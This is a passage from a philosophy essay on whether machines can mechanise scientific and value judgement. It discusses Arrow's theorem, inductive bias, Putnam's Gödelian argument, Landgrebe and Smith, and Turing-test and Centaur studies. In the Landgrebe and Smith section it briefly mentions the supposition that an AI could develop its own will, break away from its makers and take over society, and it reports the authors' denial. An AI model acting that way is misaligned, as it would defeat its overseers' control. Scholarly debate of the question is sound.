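One could rank theories by accuracy and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha rejects this because measurements contain errors. A curve that passes through every data point fits the errors too, and often predicts new points worse than a smoother curve.

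He prefers to give the rule more information, a strategy he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Rankings do not show how much better one theory is than another. A Bayesian, who measures support by probabilities, multiplies a theory's prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true). Suppose A has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.1, and B has 0.2 and 0.5. B wins by 0.10 to 0.06. If A's likelihood were 0.3, A would win by 0.18 to 0.10, although it would still rank first on prior probability and second on likelihood. The Bayesian rule avoids Arrow's result because it uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order.

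Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, replies that scientists seldom have such numbers. A statistician can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters. But when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agrees that the remedy is not always available.

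The philosopher Michael Morreau rejected unrestricted domain. He argued that if Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule need not cover the case where it is less simple. Okasha accepted this criticism but pointed out that similar impossibility results hold for many smaller sets of cases, and nobody had settled whether one holds for theory choice. The economist John Weymark gave a partial answer. With two criteria and no ties, a rule can meet the other conditions, but a single criterion will decide between at least one pair among any three theories.

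In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) suggests that scientists grade theories on each criterion instead of ranking them. He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who gives Ptolemy's theory "good" for accuracy, "good" for consistency and "fair" for simplicity, and gives Copernicus's "good", "bad" and "very good". Infinitely many rules for combining grades meet his versions of Arrow's conditions. Boyer-Kassem recommends one that compares the middle grades first. Here both middle grades are "good", and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie-break because its other grades are closer together, but Copernicus's wins if simplicity counts double.

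By using grades or Bayesian probabilities, scientists can escape Arrow's theorem in many cases, but they then face Kuhn's problem again. A machine could apply Boyer-Kassem's rule perfectly and still need someone, or something, to decide whether simplicity should count twice as much as the other criteria.

### Why learning programs need a bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a program could not avoid this by learning from data without any criteria.

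Suppose an editor describes each manuscript by whether it has new data, a proof and a clear question. These three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 kinds of manuscript. A rule labels each kind "accept" or "reject", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After a program learning the editor's rule has seen the right verdicts for five kinds, 2³ = 8 rules still fit. For each of the other three kinds, four of these rules give "accept" and four give "reject". If the program considers only whether a rule fits the examples, it has no basis for a verdict on any new kind. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 illustrates the same difficulty.

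To get further, the program needs what Mitchell called a bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." (quoted in Gordon and DesJardins). In Riddle's lecture notes (1998), the bias of a learning program is a minimal set of assumptions which, together with the examples, would let us deduce each of its outputs. The word does not imply prejudice. A bias may be a preference for short rules, or just a vocabulary too limited to express most of the 256.

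Mitchell thought a good bias could come from knowledge of the subject, from a preference for simplicity, or from what people intend to do with the result. If a false "yes" is much worse than a false "no", the program should prefer a narrower rule that gives "yes" less often. Rudner's point about the seriousness of errors therefore applies to learning as well as to the final decision.

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a more general result, one of those now known as no-free-lunch theorems. He showed that any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs that were not among the training examples, if we average over every possible assignment of outputs to inputs and give each the same weight. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs, that each prediction is simply right or wrong, and that the answers for the new inputs had no influence on which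 examples the learner received. In the manuscript example, every algorithm, including one that tosses a coin, gets an average of 1.5 of the three new kinds right.

The result depends largely on the equal weighting. If we treat all eight remaining rules as equally likely, we assume that the verdict on each new kind is a coin toss, whatever the program has seen. Few people believe that editors or planets behave like that. It follows from the theorem that a learner can do better than chance only if its bias suits the problems it meets. This applies to any way of learning, including a person's, so the theorem sets no special limit for machines. Nor does it show that all algorithms are equally good at the problems we actually have.

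### Are these biases values?

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023), argues that algorithms are often value-laden. Any set of data fits more than one generalisation, so designers must rely on criteria such as simplicity, and must decide which mistakes matter most. She builds on work by the philosopher Helen Longino, whose *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* questions the division between epistemic values, which concern knowledge, and social or political ones. Consistency with accepted beliefs, for example, looks purely epistemic, but it will favour sexist theories if the accepted beliefs about women are sexist.

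Johnson's main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined one such program, COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company that made it replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Researchers then proved that, when the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can meet that standard and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both groups. Somebody therefore has to decide which errors matter more and to whom, because an instruction to make the program accurate doesn't settle that.

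Her argument is convincing about programs like COMPAS, but weaker as a case that every bias expresses a social or moral value. A program that classifies galaxies may be built on the assumption that rotating a galaxy's picture does not change what kind of object it is, and that assumption rests on a fact about galaxies. Wolpert's theorem tends to support Norton here, because some biases suit the world better than others, whatever anyone prefers.

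### Two programs that weighed evidence

Long before current learning systems, researchers wrote programs that applied explicit criteria to cases from the history of science. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues described a series of programs called BACON in their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987). BACON received tables of numbers and searched for a combination of quantities that stayed constant. If two quantities increased together, it tried their ratio, and if one increased as the other decreased, it tried their product.

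In a simplified version of one example, three planets have distances D from the sun of 1, 4 and 9, and take times P of 1, 8 and 27 to complete an orbit. D and P increase together, so the program BACON calculates D/P, which is 1, 0.5 and 0.33. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. This constant ratio is Kepler's third law. BACON also found Boyle's law of gases and Ohm's law of electricity.

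BACON's designers had already made most of the choices that made the problem easy. They decided to compare distance and time, supplied tidy measurements, and built in the assumption that a simple constant combination of the two was worth finding. Kepler spent years looking for harmonies among the planets before he found this one. BACON is good evidence that a machine can derive a law from well-chosen measurements, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether one could choose those measurements itself.

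The philosopher Paul Thagard's 1989 paper *Explanatory Coherence* describes ECHO, a program for choosing between theories. ECHO gives each hypothesis and each piece of evidence a number that represents how acceptable it is. A link between a hypothesis and a fact it explains raises both their numbers, and a link between contradictory hypotheses makes each lower the other's number. Facts get some extra support because people have observed them. If several hypotheses are needed together to explain a fact, the program weakens each of their links, which favours simpler theories. It then updates all the numbers repeatedly until they settle, and accepts the hypotheses whose numbers are above zero.

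ECHO preferred Lavoisier's oxygen theory to phlogiston and Darwin's theory of evolution to creation, as scientists eventually did. Thagard used the same method on the arguments in two murder trials. It is impressive that one procedure handled all these cases. But Thagard decided which statements to include, what explained what, and how strong the links should be. He took the scientific arguments largely from Lavoisier's and Darwin's own writings. A supporter of phlogiston would have included the resemblance between metals in the list of facts. In both programs, people decided what the computer would weigh.

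### Could a machine learn the weights?

Sceptics can say the same of the threshold for drugs, because people still decide how bad each mistake would be. This is true of the programs so far, but the AI researcher is also right that a program given a table of these judgements makes decisions that depend on them, so it has mechanised the *use* of values. To support the specification premise, sceptics need to show that a machine could not acquire the table as well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam even argued that no program could capture the whole of rational justification. But whether a machine could acquire particular weights seems to depend on what it could learn them from.

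Machines already learn how much weight to give some epistemic values, such as simplicity, by testing predictions. Many programs choose the model with the lowest score, where the score is the model's error on the data plus λ times the number of its parameters, and λ is the weight given to simplicity. Suppose a straight line has two parameters and an error of 10, and a wavy curve has five parameters and an error of 6. With λ = 1 the scores are 12 and 11, so the program chooses the curve. With λ = 2 they are 14 and 16, so it chooses the line. A person doesn't have to set λ, because the program can set aside part of the data, fit models to the rest with several values of λ, and keep the value whose model best predicts the part it set aside.

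Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed a more fundamental way for a program to change its bias, which is to extend its own vocabulary when it cannot express the concept it needs. But Gordon and DesJardins describe changing a bias as a search among possible biases, and this search needs some basis for preferring one to another. The program that learns λ, for instance, is built on the assumptions that predictive accuracy is what counts and that future data will resemble the data it has. People are in the same position, since they also begin with ways of learning they did not choose.

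Fruitfulness is harder to learn because the results arrive late. An astronomer in 1600 could not use the next sixty years of discoveries as test data for choosing between theories. A machine might learn from many past disputes which features of new theories predicted later success. It would have far fewer examples than a program that learns λ, and the winning theories are better documented. But scientists learn from the same history, and most of them know only a small part of it. AI systems that now carry out research could in principle add results of their own.

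Moral costs are different, because no experiment on a drug will show how much worse a poisoning is than a wasted batch. But a machine can estimate how people weigh the two from the decisions they make. If a regulator approves drugs that are 97% likely to be safe and refuses those that are 95% likely, her threshold lies between those figures. Rearranging the formula for the threshold gives C1/C2 = p/(1 − p), so she treats a dangerous approval as between 19 and about 32 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, though she may never have thought of a number.

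The estimate describes the regulator's policy but does not show that the policy is right. Patients dying for lack of a treatment may think she is far too cautious, and a machine that learned from their choices would learn a different ratio. Averaging the two ratios would be another value judgement, because it settles how much each group's opinion should count. But a human committee cannot measure the right ratio either. Its members argue, listen to the people affected and answer for the result. A sceptic can reasonably insist that people should keep this decision, but that is a claim about authority and does not show that a machine would choose a worse ratio.

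## Has anyone proved that human thinking cannot be fully mechanised?

A machine can learn from people how much weight they give to simplicity, or to a poisoned patient, and the dispute about scientific evidence does not rule out its learning the rest. Some writers have tried to rule it out with mathematics. Hilary Putnam used a construction of Gödel's to argue that no program we could justifiably accept captures our whole ability to judge what is justified. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that nobody can build the kind of model of the brain that a computer would need. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues offered a theorem that learning human-like behaviour from data would take an impossible amount of computing. If one of these arguments succeeded, the specification premise would no longer depend on examples such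 as kindness and horse racing.

### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

Putnam's argument is easy to confuse with an older one that he rejected. Both concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check any proof. A system is consistent if it contains no proof of a contradiction. For any system T that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, an arithmetical sentence, Con(T), expresses T's consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, T cannot prove Con(T). We can add Con(T) to the axioms, but the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either, and so on without end.

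In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas concluded from Gödel's work that minds are not machines. The mathematician Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in 1989 and 1994, and proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. Gaifman (2000) sets out the reasoning in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*. A program that proves theorems in effect works in some formal system T, so by Gödel's result it can't prove that T will never produce a contradiction. But mathematicians who accept T's axioms as true, and see that its rules lead only from truths to truths, can conclude that T never will. They therefore know something that the program cannot prove, whichever program we choose.

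But as Gaifman points out, mathematicians' confidence in their own reasoning gives them a reason to accept Con(T) only if they recognise that T represents that reasoning. There may be another system, T*, that represents everything human mathematicians can prove, but in a way too complicated for any of them to recognise. Neither T* nor we could prove Con(T*), so there would be no difference between us and the machine. Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, made much the same objection. He imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book, which people could write down without understanding it well enough to tell whether all its proofs were correct.

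Lucas's argument does support a weaker conclusion. If a program captures all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot establish by mathematical reasoning that it does. We would be, in Gaifman's words, "machines that are unable to recognize the fact that they are machines." This limits what we can know about ourselves, but it does not show that we are not machines, just as our inability to notice that we are in a dreamless sleep does not show that we never sleep dreamlessly.

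Putnam added that mathematicians make mistakes and later correct them. A program that simulated them would also have to revise its conclusions, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs of that kind. Timothy McCarthy (2018), in *Normativity and mechanism*, mostly agrees with Putnam but shows that some of these programs are limited too. If a program revises its beliefs by a rule that a computer could follow, and meets a certain condition of rational coherence, it will fail to make some very elementary inferences from experience. To use this to argue that human thinking cannot be fully mechanised, someone would have to show that people meet the condition and still make those inferences.

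### Putnam's argument about justification

Putnam once defended functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right kind of program. His later arguments against it concern how people ought to reason. Calling a belief justified is a value judgement, because it means that someone would be right to hold the belief. A psychologist could describe every inference people make without specifying which ones are justified, and Putnam asked whether a program could specify which ones are.

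Buechner (2020), in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, distinguishes two arguments that Putnam gave. The simpler one, in the book *Representation and Reality* (1988), is about mathematical proof. Suppose a program P describes everything that people can properly prove. Some of those proofs show that a particular calculation always finishes with an answer, whatever whole number we start from. List the functions calculated in this way as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define a new function:

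d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

If f₁(1) is 3, then d(1) is 4, so d is not f₁. If f₂(2) is 10, then d(2) is 11, so d is not f₂, and likewise for every function on the list. Suppose P could prove that all its proofs are correct. P could then prove that every function on the list always gives an answer, and therefore that d does too. So d would be on the list, say as fⱼ. But then d(j) = fⱼ(j) + 1 = d(j) + 1, which is impossible. So if P's proofs are all correct, P cannot prove that they are, and if P describes all our powers of proof, neither can we.

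Buechner answers that this matters only if we demand mathematical certainty. No other science has to prove its theories with such certainty, so it's hard to see why a theory of the mind should. Following a suggestion by the logician Georg Kreisel, he notes that we might still show with less certainty, for instance by statistical reasoning, that P's proofs are correct. A machine might be able to do the same.

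This is a good answer to the argument about proof, but Putnam's more ambitious argument, in *Reflexive reflections* (1985), also covers inconclusive evidence. As Buechner reconstructs it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose P is a program that accepts a statement on some evidence exactly when a person with that evidence would be justified in accepting it.
2. By Gödel's method, we can construct a mathematical sentence G that is true if and only if P does not accept G on any evidence.
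3. If P accepted G, then G would be false, and anyone who reasoned as P prescribes would believe a mathematical falsehood. So we are justified in adopting P as a correct account of justification only if we are justified in believing that P never accepts G.
4. But if P never accepts G, then G is true. So we would be justified in accepting G.
5. P accepts whatever we are justified in accepting. So P accepts G, which contradicts what we had to believe in step 3.

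Putnam concluded that we could never be justified in accepting any program as a complete and correct account of our own justified reasoning. His argument depends mostly on step 3, where a person who adopts P also has to vouch for it. Unlike Lucas, Putnam did not claim that people can see a truth that the machine misses, and his argument applies to programs of any length.

Buechner doubts that anyone can translate words such as "evidence" and "justified" into arithmetic, as step 2 requires. This objection seems weak, because Putnam assumed for the sake of argument that a program captures justification, and logicians know how to use arithmetic to describe how any program works.

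Buechner also argues that the position undermines itself if we extend it, as Putnam did in 1988, to all human methods of inquiry. As Hensel and Miłkowski (2014) summarise the problem in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, if we cannot establish with any credibility that our methods are consistent, we have no reason to trust the methods Putnam used to reach this conclusion. But people are often justified in relying on a method they haven't shown to be consistent. Children, for example, were justified in trusting addition before Gödel, and they still are. So Putnam's argument may well survive this objection.

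A better reply is to accept the conclusion but question whether it is specific to machines. Putnam noted that P could be any procedure that mathematicians can define, including one that no computer could carry out. His argument therefore also works against a person who thinks her mind follows some definite but non-computable procedure. It applies to a machine that reasons about what it is justified in believing, too, because the machine could not justifiably accept a complete account of its own standards. Putnam found a limit on self-description that applies to anything that judges its own judgement. An outsider who judged by different standards could accept P as an account of our standards without contradicting herself.

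If Putnam is right, no team of programmers will ever write down all of good human judgement and be justified in saying that the list is complete. Polanyi would have welcomed that result about written rules. But it would not stop programmers from writing a complete program without knowing that they had, or from training a network whose workings nobody can state, as most AI researchers now do. Putnam was not claiming that anything physically mysterious happens when a person judges well. In his review of Penrose, he wrote that our failure to reduce our norms to a program "is hardly a problem for physics".

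### Can anyone model a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, agree that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they reach a much stronger conclusion than Putnam's. They think that Dreyfus was right about AI but gave the wrong sort of reasons, and they offer mathematical ones. They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose intelligence at least equals that of human beings, or which copes about as well as people do with the problems that arise in the human world. They argue that it is impossible, and that engineers will never even match the general abilities of a crow. Slightly shortened, the argument is:

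1. To build such a system, we would need technology with an intelligence at least comparable to ours.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, we need a mathematical model that lets us predict the behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
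6. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Complex systems, such as a turbulent river, consist of many parts that affect one another in changing ways. A simple equation shows one reason such systems can be hard to predict. Start with a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. The sequences starting from 0.3 and 0.300001 look identical at first, but the gap between them roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about twenty steps they no longer resemble each other. Mathematicians call this chaos. An error of one part in a million in measuring the starting value would soon make useful prediction impossible.

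The same example shows why step 3 is doubtful. The two sequences differ, but they have the same range and the same sort of jumps. If an engineer copied a referee's brain slightly inaccurately, the copy's thoughts might diverge from the referee's within a second, but the copy might still write a competent review. For most purposes, we don't need a copy whose thoughts keep matching the original's. A locum doctor can be qualified without being able to predict what the doctor she replaces would have said to each patient.

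Landgrebe and Smith could reply that we know the rule for the sequences of numbers, whereas nobody has the equations for a brain. That is true, and may remain so for a very long time. They go further and argue that nobody will ever find the equations, because doing so would take discoveries even more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and physicists as good as Feynman and Heisenberg thought no such advance was possible. This is some reason to expect that nobody will model the brain soon, but the opinions of great physicists don't prove that it can't be done.

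Step 2 matters even more, because without it the argument would only rule out copying the brain. Landgrebe and Smith consider other strategies and reject them, but the mathematics of complex systems bears only on whether we can model a brain, not on whether something unlike a brain could do the same work. They compare their thesis to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, but the laws of thermodynamics rule out every such machine, whatever its design, while their mathematics, even if it is entirely correct, rules out only one design, a model of the brain.

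Language is a useful test because Landgrebe and Smith took a clear position on it. Their chapter "Why machines will not master human language" includes a section on why conversation machines are "doomed to fail". The book came out in August 2022. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which held fluent conversations on almost any subject and contained no model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith can say that fluent conversation falls short of mastery, and they had already discounted the success of translation and image-recognition programs as narrow. But if each new ability counts as narrow once a machine has it, step 2 becomes very hard to test.

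The human will plays a smaller part in the argument than the book's title might suggest, and it appears in none of the numbered steps. Some people who expect artificial general intelligence think it will develop a will of its own and break away from its makers. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a machine able to "will" a takeover of society is as impossible as one more powerful than people. They discuss intentions together with "drivenness", a term for the way a flow of energy keeps a system active and away from equilibrium, as food does for an animal. On this account a person's will is part of what the nervous system does, so nobody can model the will without modelling the nervous system.

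The argument about the will therefore depends on the argument about modelling and is not a separate proof. It also has little bearing on how well a machine does a job that somebody gives it. A program that finds faults in manuscripts needs an instruction to start, and an editor can give it one. Landgrebe and Smith would probably agree, since they call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI they think are achievable. Landgrebe's company also sells systems for tasks such as handling insurance claims.

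### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, consider it useful to think of human cognition as a form of computation, and they want AI to help psychologists build theories. But they object to what van Rooij calls "makeism", the attempt to build models that mimic human intelligence. They claim to have proved that making a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and they conclude in their abstract that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

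A problem is intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows explosively with its size. Suppose one method needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and another needs 2ⁿ. For n = 100, the first method needs 10,000 steps and the second about 10³⁰. A computer that performed a billion steps a second would finish the first almost at once and the second in about 40 trillion years.

The theorem concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes in full. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. From these she must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

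Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that would be suitably human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situations. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be in Bₛ. The program has to beat this chance by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

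Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and 10 of them are human-like. A random reply is then right 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to be right only 1.01% of the time, and the engineer needs only a similarly small probability of finding such a program. According to the theorem, no practical method can guarantee even this. Accepting an approximate answer, a common way to deal with intractable problems, wouldn't help here because the theorem already covers very poor approximations.

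The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. We are given examples that each pair a string of 0s and 1s with a single 0 or 1. We are also promised that either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to find out which is true. Suppose we had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could give it these examples and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program clearly beat a coin toss, we could conclude that a perfect predictor exists, and if the method kept failing, that none does. We would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so the fast method cannot exist.

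Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes. D starts as a source of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then we could not use it to solve that problem. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method learns from *every* such source, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s. For example, a computer can quickly produce examples of a cryptographic hash function's inputs and outputs, but the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from them. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn.

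To show that something has gone wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with pictures. Suppose the task is to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn. But the proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it would apply equally well to the brightness of images and "prove" that an easy task is intractable. The objection seems to me fatal to the claim that van Rooij and colleagues made, though not to the mathematics.

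They had described their result as a lower bound. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, and reasoned that real engineers must face a task at least as hard as hers. But her task is harder than theirs in one respect, because she has to be ready for every possible source of examples, while they only have to learn from people. Similarly, timetabling can be intractable in general, even though a particular school's timetable may be easy to draw up.

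Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including a hash function, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that it is not clear that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads, and that examples that include the written working may be much easier to learn from. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict messages that someone has encoded with a secret random key. A successful repair would need an example of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

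Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. He thinks a repaired proof of intractability would need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for a learning program's bias, which matters here for the same reason as in the no-free-lunch theorem. A more modest version of the result is defensible. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, describes the problem in its account of a talk by van Rooij as intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". On that reading, anyone who expects learning to work needs to explain what makes human behaviour learnable.

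Nobody has a complete account of what makes human behaviour learnable, but there is evidence that it has the necessary structure. Children learn to behave like the people around them, with the help of whatever biases they inherit. Language models typically choose among tens of thousands of fragments when they predict the next piece of a text, and they are right far more often than chance. If human writing were as patternless as the output of a hash function, training would not have improved their predictions. The worst case in the theorem is therefore a poor guide to what people write, although writing is only part of human behaviour and this evidence does not show that a machine could learn everything people do.

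### Whole minds and single tasks

The three arguments concern different ways of mechanising thinking. Putnam's is about writing down a program that we could justifiably accept as complete. Landgrebe and Smith's mathematics is about copying the brain. To extend it to written rules or learning, they need the further claim that copying the brain is the only way to mechanise thinking. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, and would not apply to a brain copied neuron by neuron.

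Even if all three arguments were sound, they would not set a limit on how well a machine could referee papers. Putnam's program has to capture everything people are justified in believing, but a useful referee needs much less. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a machine could cope with the whole range of human problems, but accept that it may do very well at some. Van Rooij and colleagues' engineer has to build a program that imitates people in every situation in D, using only data on what people did. Their theorem does not cover a chess program that learns from winning and losing, because such a program does not have to play like a person.

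## How closely do machines now imitate human judgement?

Theorems have not settled whether a machine can learn to judge as people do, but researchers can compare human and machine judgements directly. They have done so many times since 2023, and the results depend heavily on what they count as imitation.

The easiest way to compare a machine's verdicts on manuscripts with a human referee's is to measure how often they match. Matching the referee's mistakes is harder. If the machine and the human are each right about 80% of papers, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of papers, mostly because both are right. A perfect imitator would agree with the human on every paper, including the 20% the human gets wrong. Researchers can also change the conditions, for instance by repairing the fatal error in a paper, and see whether both verdicts change. Or they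 can compare what the machine and the human attended to and how it led to their verdicts. A machine may match people's answers and fail the other comparisons, because many different procedures give the same answers in easy cases.

### Persuading a judge

Turing proposed the best-known test of imitation in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test on two separate groups of participants. Each judge spent five minutes talking to another participant and to one of four systems at the same time, then chose the one that seemed human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was chosen 56% of the time. GPT-4o, which had no persona, was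 chosen 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a program Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that mostly turned people's statements back into questions.

A perfect imitation would be picked as the human half the time, because judges could only guess. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they evidently could tell it from a person but mistook which was which. LLaMa was picked 56% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance, so in this sense it was the better imitation.

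The persona also made a large difference. Without it, the same GPT-4.5 network won only 36% of its games. The instructions had mainly changed its manner, not its knowledge. In an earlier test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) asked judges for the reasons for their verdicts. The most common concerned linguistic style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%). Judges are not very good at recognising people, either. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges talked to one partner at a time and identified real people as human only 67% of the time.

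*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in Finland, where the researchers had predicted that the language and culture would give the model away. The judges' final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. So few games can't rule out a modest advantage for the judges, but there was no sign of the large one the researchers expected. Speech seems to be harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges were right about 73% of the time.

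These tests show that a machine can pass for a person in an ordinary typed conversation. They hardly measure judgement, because few people use five minutes of small talk to find out whether a stranger can weigh evidence. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that the test discourages a machine from seeming too clever, since a judge would notice if it did a long sum instantly. A machine could fail for that reason and still be very good at refereeing papers.

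### Predicting what people choose

Psychology experiments are a better test because researchers have exact records of what people did in them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used such records to build Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices. They collected 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, wrote each one out in ordinary English, and called the collection Psych-101. In many of the experiments, participants choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, like the decks in the card game that E.V.R. played badly. Others test memory, learning or planning.

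Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left its roughly 70 billion numbers unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones, which they adjusted by training on Psych-101. They applied the usual penalty, −log p, only to the participants' choices, so that the model learned to predict those and not the experimenters' instructions. Training took about five days on one chip.

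The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44) would get a penalty of 0.44. The other two scores correspond to about 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The gain is not huge, and no model could reach 100%, because people are partly unpredictable.

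Centaur could also play the games itself. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In another, its runs varied as people do, with some relying on planning, some on habit and some on a mixture. In a study where participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial player, Centaur was right about people 64% of the time and about the artificial player only 35%. The original participants were also worse at predicting the artificial player.

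Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. Psych-101 included a game about spaceships looking for treasure on other planets, and Centaur still predicted people well when the same game was about magic carpets. It also predicted choices among three options after training on games with two options or with more than three. It did better than Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. But its penalty there was 1.65, against Llama's 1.92, so it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19%.

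### Does Centaur read the instructions?

Critics objected more to the claim that Centaur captures human thinking than to its predictions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it fitted people best and removed the information needed to do them. They deleted the instructions in one version, replaced them with an order to always answer J in another, and kept only the sequence of choices in a third. They reasoned that a model that understood the task should do badly without the instructions and should always answer J when told to. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks in the first two versions and on two tasks in the third.

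Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data. People often repeat their last choice or alternate, and a model can use such habits to predict choices without any information about the task. That explains the results of the third version well, and it suggests that the psychologists' models were rather easy to beat. The version with misleading instructions is less convincing evidence. Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, not to follow instructions, and the text showed participants pressing keys other than the ones they were told to press. Anyone who had watched a person ignore an instruction for fifty rounds should expect her to ignore it in the next. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions, so it does make some use of them.

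Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. They found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, mentions that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. A person can usually repeat about seven digits. A transformer can access the whole list, so nothing in its design makes it forget the eighth. Centaur imitates people's limits where the data contain them and otherwise has the abilities of a language model.

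*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching human behaviour does not show that a model shares the mechanism behind it. That criticism is correct, but it matters more to a psychologist who wants to know how people think than to an engineer who only wants the same choices. Centaur is also another machine that learned what nobody had described, since its method, as *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out, does not require the psychologist to design a model at all.

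Centaur has a serious weakness, though, as evidence about value judgement. In nearly all these experiments, the experimenters told participants what to aim for, usually points, so participants had to decide how to get more points but not whether points were worth having.

### Rating right and wrong

Moral judgement is closer to what the sceptics have in mind. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal, so this result does not by itself show that machines had nearly mastered moral judgement. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1.

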